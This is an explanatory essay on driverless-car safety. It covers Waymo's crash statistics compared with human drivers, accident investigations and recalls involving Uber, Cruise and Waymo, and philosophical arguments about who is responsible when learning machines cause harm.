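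The three researchers then read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes if an airbag deployed, and usually no if someone complained of pain but left the scene. They kept the 80 crashes they marked yes and the 79 they marked maybe, which together make up 22% of the total. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of these 159 crashes, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

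The result depends heavily on this judgement. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would put Waymo's rate 83% above the human rate, and counting only the 25 definite yeses would put it 88% below. Including the maybes was a cautious choice.

To check their coding, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the reports. They found them in 16% of the crashes they had coded "no", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 68% of those coded "yes". They conclude that their coding was consistent and that, if anything, they counted too many crashes. The second conclusion is doubtful because the "no" group was large. Police were involved in about 180 of all 736 crashes, more than the 159 that the researchers kept. If the same shares hold for Waymo's driverless cars, the reduction is about 59%, not 68%. But police may be more likely to attend a minor crash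 when a robotaxi is involved, so the true reduction could lie between the two.

### Why San Francisco gives 35%, 75% or 90%

The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% below in Los Angeles and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), or 3% higher according to the full paper. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is compatible with anything from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. The San Francisco figure is based on only 25 crashes, and its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 58% fewer crashes.

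Waymo reports on its hub 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. This exceeds the 35% reduction in the IIHS figures partly because the 35% covers all police-reportable crashes. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a reduction of about 75%, based on five crashes.

The rest of the gap comes mostly from the benchmark. IIHS puts the human injury rate at 1.27 per million miles, and Waymo at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes would raise the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap is presumably due to location, since IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo weights its benchmark towards the dense streets where its cars work. Dense streets are the fairer comparison, but the weighting makes the result depend on a model. The injury rate reported on the hub for Waymo's cars, 0.67, is still about 64% below the corrected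 IIHS figure of 1.9.

The two sources also cover different periods. Waymo had driven 16 million miles in San Francisco by the end of 2024 and 82 million by June 2026. Across all cities, however, the sources report similar reductions in injuries, 81% and 82%.

### Deaths

Americans suffered 1.20 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. Over Waymo's mileage, that rate predicts

1.20 × 2.713 ≈ 3.3 deaths

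If there had been no deaths, Waymo could just about have claimed, at 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was below the national rate. But by September 2025, after 127 million miles, its cars had already been in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a traffic light, including a Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and a different car then struck and killed the rider.

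Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, divided Waymo's miles by the deaths and got one death per 64 million miles. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, compared this with about one death per 80 million miles for American drivers, which makes Waymo look worse. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that the comparison mixes deaths with vehicles' involvement in fatal crashes. Vehicles are involved in fatal crashes more often than people die in them, because many of these crashes involve several vehicles. The magazine calculated that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles. IIHS data for Waymo's cities give one per 45 million miles, or 2.8 over the distance in which Waymo was involved in two.

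Philip Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, instead divides each death equally among the vehicles involved. The two crashes involved three and seven vehicles, so Waymo's share is about 0.47 deaths, compared with 1.5 at the human rate.

The reply is right about the units, but two crashes are too few to support either side. They are consistent with a true rate anywhere from less than a tenth of the human rate to about two and a half times it. The later data are also inconclusive. The hub counts fatal and serious-injury crashes together and lists three up to June 2026, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which Waymo couldn't get a police report. Human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, but a fleet with the same fatal crash rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

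In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, written when Waymo was giving 50,000 rides a week, Koopman calculated that the company would need about 300 million miles without a death to match human drivers, which would take some 20 years. He described the company's claims to be saving lives as hype. The fleet has grown much faster than he assumed, but it has been in fatal crashes. More recently, he estimated that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, which would take over eight more years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in March 2026. Waymo agrees that it can't yet draw statistical conclusions about deaths alone.

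The remaining dispute is whether injury rates are a reliable guide to death rates. The Argument predicts that a fleet with far fewer serious injuries, airbag deployments and pedestrian collisions will very probably have fewer deaths too. That is reasonable, and a city deciding whether to admit Waymo can't wait for certainty. But injury data can't measure how often a car traveling at full speed fails to detect someone, and these rare failures could keep deaths from falling as much as injuries.

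### Empty cars, slow streets and remote staff

Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison, 31 involved empty cars, which had no occupants to injure. Koopman told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis, because a robotaxi is empty about half the time and carries one person the other half, while a taxi also has a driver.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars lower the share of crashes with injuries across all companies. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes studied, 44% of those in which the driverless car had passengers, and 66% of comparable human crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes. They don't explain the lower rate of airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

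Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's transport research centre Mcity, objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the comparison only partly answers this objection, because 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, against 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage for each speed limit, nobody can tell how much of Waymo's safety advantage comes from driving on slower roads.

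The average human driver is also a modest standard, since the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Researchers don't know how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so they can't calculate a separate crash rate for them. They can, however, compare driverless cars with newer human-driven cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021.

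Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's robotics centre, argues that safety claims should include how often remote staff help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside audit found its remote assistance follows industry best practice. That finding doesn't show how often the assistance prevents a crash, so the crash record reflects the combined performance of the cars and the remote staff.

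Liu also told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased analysis and lacked the raw data. Waymo does publish a list of its crashes and its mileage by area, which outsiders use. For example, Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 injury or airbag crashes from August 2025 to March 2026, a period in which Waymo's cars probably drove more than 100 million miles. The IIHS study, published six months after Liu's comment, also partly answers his objection, although it still relies on Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions.

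### Companies that publish no mileage

Nobody can calculate comparable crash rates for Waymo's rivals. The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. For example, Teoh and colleagues found 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but could not work out a rate without the total distance driven.

Jang tried to get around this by comparing the mix of crash types, using a language model to classify 2,450 incidents from all companies. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half that among human drivers, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was also lower. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car seldom ran into the other vehicle. This comparison is useful for finding weaknesses, but it does not measure how often cars crash, so a company whose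 cars crashed ten times as often as human drivers would look normal if the mix of crash types were the same.

The federal data are easy to misread in other ways. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets almost only Waymo's reports. Companies also tow their own cars after minor damage, which makes towing a poor sign of severity. They also write the crash descriptions themselves. In 26 cases, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model identified this from the description in only 7. People who read such descriptions, as the IIHS researchers did, may make the same mistake.

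In an April 2026 letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location and one main record per crash, and asked that companies no longer be allowed to black out entire descriptions. It also wanted the data to distinguish staff who steer a car remotely from those who only advise it.

Without such data, people could easily infer from Waymo's record that other companies' cars are safer than they are. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills assessed and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Such tests aren't equivalent to a taxi service on public roads, but the gap between this system and Waymo's is far too large for a single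 safety record to represent all driverless cars.

### New software and faults that an average hides

Koopman wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo pools the miles from all its versions, as researchers commonly do for other safety technology, and notes that dividing them by version would leave too few crasheses in each group. Its successive data releases give some reassurance. The reduction in injury crashes was 82% at 170 million miles, at 220 million (Waymo, 2026) and at 271 million, so the later miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones.

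A brief fault would hardly affect these totals. If a bad update tripled the injury crash rate for a week, the fleet would have about eight injury crashes in that week's 4 million miles instead of about three, and the cumulative reduction would fall from 82.1% to 81.6%.

A fault that affects few people can go unnoticed in crash rates for much longer. Over Waymo's 271 million miles, human drivers would have had about 93 injury crashes with pedestrians, and Waymo had 7. If 1% of such crashes involve wheelchair users, human drivers would have had about one. A car twice as dangerous to wheelchair users would be expected to have about two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Some faults, such as the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses, cause no crashes for a long time.

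Koopman rejects comparing averages for now, and expects society to insist on comparing robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident. Examining individual incidents also makes engineering sense, because a single strange failure may reveal a fault that every car in the fleet shares, whereas one driver's mistake is weak evidence about other drivers.

### What a crash record adds to a safety case

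Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do, even though nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels. A system can therefore drive more safely than the average person without a complete specification, at least on the streets where Waymo operates. Waymo's record also reflects the lidar, the maps, the validation layer, the remote staff and the company's choice of where to drive, so it doesn't show that the learned components are reliable by themselves.

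Crash evidence also arrives only after release, so Waymo uses the hub to check its safety case, not to decide whether new software is safe enough. Past crashes are most useful for that decision as evidence about the company's release process, which stays much the same when the network's weights change. Waymo already predicts the collision risk of each candidate release. If it published those predictions before release and the results afterwards, outsiders could see how often the process had been right and judge how much to trust the next version before it is released.

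## Accident investigations and recalls

Developers can't learn from crash rates what went wrong or what to repair, but investigators can sometimes find the cause of a crash from logs and video. A learned component may have given a wrong output, the surrounding software may have handled that output badly, a human may have failed to step in, or the company may have neglected a risk it should have foreseen. Four American cases involve these failures in different combinations.

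### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's logs. These are the main entries in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

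| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
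| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds back from emergency braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow gently |

The radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away, which left plenty of room to stop. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, but that mistake alone need not have killed her. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions, which it discarded whenever the classification changed. It couldn't calculate speed from a single position, so after each change it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software treated her as travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or a cyclist normally would.

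A car can calculate that an object is moving sideways into the lane without identifying it as a person or a bicycle. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking. During that second, the software could check the hazard again or the operator could take over, but no alarm alerted her. After that, the car would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. By then it couldn't, so the software planned to slow the car gently.

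Removing the one-second wait alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 35, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up. Without the wait or that limit, braking at the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared for the full 1.2 seconds would have reduced it to about 18 mph. The car lost far more time in the previous four seconds, while the software kept reclassifying her.

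The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the radars of the Volvo and Uber systems could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

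The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and up again about one second before. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond in time to prevent the crash.

Uber had made this kind of inattention more likely. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, even though such checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, so Uber could have anticipated the situation.

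The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Because the agency expected an experimental system to make mistakes, much of its criticism concerned the safeguards that Uber had removed or never installed.

### Cruise's collision in San Francisco

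On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the car had correctly detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian and the other vehicle before the impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the car could not have predicted that the other driver would throw her in front of it.

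The car's left wheel ran over her before the car stopped. The car should then have stayed where it was, but its software had misclassified the frontal impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to pull over to the kerb. The car moved forward about 20 feet at 7.7 mph with the woman underneath. The software also had the car's position wrong and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a camera on the left side the whole time. According to Fox Business, the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track her.

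Pulling over is often the safest thing to do after a minor collision, because a car stopped in traffic can cause another one. In this case, pulling over caused further injuries. According to the investigation, as quoted by IoT World Today, an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

Cruise also had remote staff who could assist its cars, but the investigation couldn't establish exactly what they saw that evening, according to Fortune (2024). They would have had little time to help once the car was moving again, since a car travelling at 7.7 mph covers 20 feet in about two seconds.

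In early communications with some regulators, Cruise said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but not that it had then dragged her (Fortune, 2024). On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that this was partly because it had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what it had told officials. The firm found that staff had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in several meetings, but connection problems made it hard or impossible for some regulators to see it. Nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging aloud. According to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*, the evidence did not establish that anyone meant to mislead the regulators. The blogger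 Dan Luu notes in a summary of the law firm's report that the DMV maintained that the video it was shown didn't include the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits General Motors' own. The finding about intent therefore deserves some caution, although the report also contains much that embarrassed Cruise.

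Omitting the dragging mattered for engineering as well as for trust. Without that detail, the incident appeared to be a crash that another driver caused and the Cruise car could hardly have avoided. A regulator who knew only that much would have had no reason to examine how the car identified collisions or when it pulled over.

### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children, with some exceptions for wide or divided roads. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a news report. The fleet was then driving about two million miles a week, and the agency judged that similar incidents had very likely already happened, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped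 school bus* (2025).

Schools in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 school bus violations by Waymo vehicles by late November and asked the company to stop operating while children travelled to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), NHTSA's head of defect investigations, asked Waymo whether it would comply, whether it had repaired the software, and whether it planned a recall. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations.

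Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, and does not always require taking cars off the road. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included a feature that moved the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August, Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicted the behavior of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on.

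Both parts had a sensible purpose. The feature had existed for some time without causing this problem, and better prediction normally makes a car safer. The danger came from combining them, so testing either part alone could easily have missed it. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritizes clearing the way when a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo said the software update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin schools reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that by mid-January the schools had counted 24 incidents and were still asking Waymo to suspend service at school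 times. The NTSB began its own investigation, which also covers a violation on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

One of the later incidents involved a mistake by a remote human agent. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, including why the software needed human help.

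On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported the repair complete. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency wants to determine what caused the later incidents and whether the repair was adequate. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it does not mean that NHTSA has found the repair failed.

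Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". This is limited evidence of improvement, because schools close for the summer and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate how the rate changed.

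Most of the violations can come after a repair even if the repair lowered their rate. Suppose Waymo's cars illegally passed 10 buses a month for two months before the update and 5 a month for six months after it. Then 30 of the 50 violations would have come after the update, even though the rate had halved. Still, halving the rate may not be enough when children are crossing the road.

Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, concluded early in 2026 that the recall had not fully addressed the problem. He was right about the problem as a whole, since the violations continued, but it is less clear whether the update removed the particular fault that Waymo described. Waymo's engineers found that fault while investigating an increase in the rate of these incidents, which suggests that its cars had sometimes passed buses before the August release. The update could have removed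 the new fault and left older ones in place.

### Closed ramps and construction zones

Waymo had a similar difficulty on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars detect and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to issue a recall. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported that the recall covered nearly 3,900 cars.

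Waymo gave two causes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes drove into one because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Better detection would address only the first problem, while the second requires better planning. Waymo joined the causes with "and/or", so the filing doesn't establish which one applied to each car in the Bay Area.

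The new software improves recognition of construction zones, gives them priority over other hazards, and slows the car when it may have entered one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and expanded what remote staff can do if a car enters a construction zone. It began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed some freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

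Slowing down when the car may be in a construction zone is a sensible addition because the car doesn't have to be certain that it is in one. But a car that slows for a construction zone that isn't there could cause a collision on a busy freeway. Waymo's filing includes no figures for missed zones or false alarms before and after the update.

### What failed in each case

| Case | Software | Human backup | Company | Was learning the cause? |
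|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Changing classifications, discarded positions, limited braking | Operator was watching her phone | Removed safeguards and rarely checked operators | Possibly, for the classifications |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Mistook the type of collision and the car's lane, then pulled over | What remote staff saw is unclear | Did not clearly disclose the dragging | Not stated |
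| Waymo, school buses | Drove on to avoid blocking the bus, after a change in prediction | Remote agent gave a wrong answer in one later incident | Released the change without catching its effect | Not stated |
| Waymo, construction zones | Missed the zone or gave other hazards priority | Waymo expanded remote assistance afterwards | Earlier measures did not prevent the May incidents | Not stated |

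In every case, the software's mistake became dangerous partly because of how engineers had connected the software's parts. Either better pedestrian recognition or a tracker that kept her earlier positions might have saved the woman in Tempe. Cruise's software recognised the pedestrian before the collision but failed afterwards. These cases support the view that a safety case for a learned component has to be part of a safety case for the whole car.

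Accident investigations are weaker evidence about machine learning itself. The NTSB mentions machine learning in discussing how automated cars are developed in general, but does not specify which parts of Uber's software were learned. It also gives two accounts of the misclassification. In one place it says the software failed to classify the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, which would be a fault in classification. Elsewhere it says the software could identify pedestrians outside crosswalks but did not predict that they would cross the road, which would be a fault in prediction.

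Waymo's two short recall filings describe the behavior but leave the "Description of the cause" box empty. Waymo uses neural networks for prediction, so a learned component was probably involved in the school-bus fault. But a change in "the method for predicting the intended behavior of other agents" could mean new training data, a different network or new code around the same network. The rule about clearing the way for buses could also have been hand-written, learned or a mixture.

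In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for more detail than the recall form provides. Waymo had to explain the decision behind each school-bus incident and supply video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. Where the behavior was still "not fully interpretable", Waymo had to add views of other elements that influenced the decision. Waymo's readable outputs can supply much of this, but they don't show what the embeddings contributed.

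### Repairing a rule and repairing a network

Uber's one-second wait is a good example of a fault in conventional software. An engineer could find the instruction, see why it delayed the brakes and delete it. Because the wait was there to prevent needless braking, Uber shortened it in steps and checked for side effects before removing it completely. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so the result is weak evidence about driving at 45 mph.

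The cause of a wrong classification by a neural network is harder to find. Suppose Uber's classifier was a trained network. The log records that its output changed from "vehicle" to "unknown object" to "bicycle", but not why. The training images may have included too few people pushing bicycles, or too few at night, or the labels may have been inconsistent. Engineers could digitally remove the bicycle from the recorded scene and run the network again. If it then recognised a pedestrian, they would know that the bicycle had affected the classification in that scene, but not whether a pram or a shopping trolley would have the same effect.

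Engineers can't directly delete a mistake from a neural network. To correct how it classifies people pushing bicycles, they might add thousands of images of them and retrain it, but this could also make it more likely to mistake slow cyclists for pedestrians. If the planner expects pedestrians to move at walking pace, the car might then leave a cyclist too little room. In the school-bus fault, whatever its technical cause, a change intended to improve prediction similarly made a different part of the software behave dangerously.

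A hand-written rule can sometimes limit the effect of a fault in a learned component. A rule that the car must stay still while a school bus's lights are flashing would override a bad plan, and a reviewer could check it. But the rule works only if the car recognises the bus and its lights. On 12 January that recognition was uncertain, so the rule would not have prevented the incident unless it also required the car to wait in such cases. A car that did so would block traffic, including behind ordinary city buses.

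Developers usually replay the original incident first to show that a repair has worked. Uber did this in simulation with software from September 2018, which correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This check was necessary, but the engineers had changed the software with that scene in mind. A network that has learned to handle one recorded pedestrian may still fail with a slightly different one.

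Evidence about new scenes takes much longer to collect. Suppose a faulty version illegally passes one stopped school bus in 500, and the developers want to show with 95% confidence that the repaired version passes fewer than one in 5,000. By the rule of three, they need about 15,000 encounters without a violation. If the fault is a coding error, engineers can sometimes prove instead that the faulty instruction can no longer run.

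A fault caused by several hand-written rules may also take months to trace, but once engineers find it, they can check whether the same conditions occur elsewhere in the code.

### How often these failures happen

Investigators study incidents that somebody noticed, so a list of cases is a poor guide to how often incidents happen. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record passing cars, which helps explain why so many of the known violations come from that city. A Waymo car that passed a bus without a camera might have left no record outside the company.

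State school transport directors estimate from a survey that human drivers pass stopped school buses 42 million times a year across the United States, according to Education Week (2026). School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's schools counted thousands of violations in one school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so these totals can't show which is more likely to pass a stopped bus.

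Testing Waymo's claim that its updated software does better than people around stopped school buses requires knowing how many of these buses its cars and human drivers each encountered. If Waymo's cars passed 20 of the 10,000 stopped buses they met, their rate would be one in 500. If they met 100,000, it would be one in 5,000. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus.

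A case report also can't always establish whether a human driver would have avoided the accident. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who ran out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries. An attentive driver might have slowed down earlier because children were getting out of cars, or might not have braked any sooner than the Waymo car did. The NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating.

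These reports also omit the accidents that a car avoided. Waymo's crash record is better evidence of its overall risk, although the school-bus violations in the recall would barely affect that record, because none led to a collision. Even a few incidents can be very useful for finding such faults, because the cars run the same software. When seven cars enter closed lanes on the same day, their mistakes are not independent, and every other car with that software may do the same thing when it meets a similar arrangement of cones.

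## Responsibility for harm and the fair sharing of risk

Investigators can sometimes trace a crash to a neural network's wrong prediction, but it makes little sense to blame the network. Someone still has to be accountable for the harm, and decisions remain about how much risk a company may impose on a city and which residents should bear it.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. The argument has four steps:

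1. It is fair to blame people for harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator or the manufacturer has that control. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they answer for the results while it works as described. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on its experience, and nobody can read that behaviour from a network's weights. Neither the operator nor the manufacturer can therefore predict what it will do in a particular situation.
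4. So when the machine causes harm, it may be unfair to blame either of them.

Someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. Matthias contrasts this with a Mars rover that learns from video which terrain is easy to cross. If the rover drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the rover learned the faulty behaviour after landing.

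The argument relies heavily on machines that keep learning while in use. A carmaker can freeze a network's weights before release, as AMLAS assumes, and people then decide whether that version goes on the road. They have more control than the rover's programmer. But the third step still partly holds, because nobody can work out from frozen weights how a car will respond to every scene.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

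In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asks who should be tried for the aircraft's attack.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets. Blaming them for choices they couldn't predict would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as officers do when they fire artillery that may land off target, but Sparrow thinks blaming the officer becomes unfair once the weapon really selects its own targets. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer, which Sparrow doesn't expect in the foreseeable future. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can act outside their commander's control but aren't mature enough to bear full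 responsibility.

Sparrow concludes that using autonomous weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. That premise is much less plausible for road traffic. People accept that some road deaths are nobody's fault, such as when a driver has an unforeseeable heart attack. A driverless taxi that fails to detect a pedestrian also resembles a stray artillery shell more than a child soldier, since it has no purposes of its own. By Sparrow's reasoning about artillery, responsibility would lie with whoever put the taxi on the road.

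### Control and knowledge in the design of a car

Burton and colleagues argue that the responsibility gap has the same causes as the semantic gap, including the transfer of decisions from people to machines. They apply the conditions of control and knowledge to a car's manufacturer. The manufacturer has control if the car behaves as the manufacturer intends, and knowledge if it understands what behaviour its specification will produce.

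Suppose an obstacle blocks an autonomous car's lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line. Many human drivers would cross it. If the manufacturer never decided what the car should do, the car's behaviour reflects nobody's intention. Burton and colleagues consider such cases more useful than the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose between killing five people and killing one. Engineers design cars to slow down early and avoid that dilemma, rather than specifying which choice to make.

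As a partial remedy, Burton and colleagues recommend reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. People revise their judgements about particular cases and their general principles in light of each other until the two fit together. A design team might first agree that the car may cross the line when the oncoming lane is empty. It might then notice that this would let the car swing out beside a school entrance, and add an exception. The manufacturer could then explain and defend its decision. The method doesn't show that a trained network will follow the decision, and Burton and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover events after the design stage.

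They also say that ignorance is no excuse when it results from negligence, which narrows the gap considerably in practice. For example, Uber could have prepared for the situation in Tempe regardless of what its software had learned.

### Meaningful human control and blame on operators

Another reply to Matthias and Sparrow is to keep people in meaningful control. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes two parts of this idea. The system should respond to the considerations that matter to the people it affects. For example, a lone passenger at night might not want a shared robotaxi to pick up a drunken stag party. People must also be able to stop the system in practice, which requires time, knowledge, skill and accessible controls.

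Sparrow expects human control to erode in war, because combat is getting too fast for people to make decisions and an enemy can cut communication links. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a computer to identify the target.

Road vehicles have similar problems. Suppose a remote worker looks after 20 cars, and each needs a minute's help once an hour. The worker is busy for 20 minutes of every hour, so about one request in three arrives while they are helping another car. A short wait does little harm if the car has stopped, but if the car is about to hit someone, the worker has no meaningful control even when free to answer.

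The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish observed that the nearest human operator often takes the blame in such cases. She called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the passengers, because the operator takes blame that might otherwise reach the company or its technology. The Tempe operator was at fault for watching her phone, but blaming only her would have overlooked the safeguards that Uber had removed.

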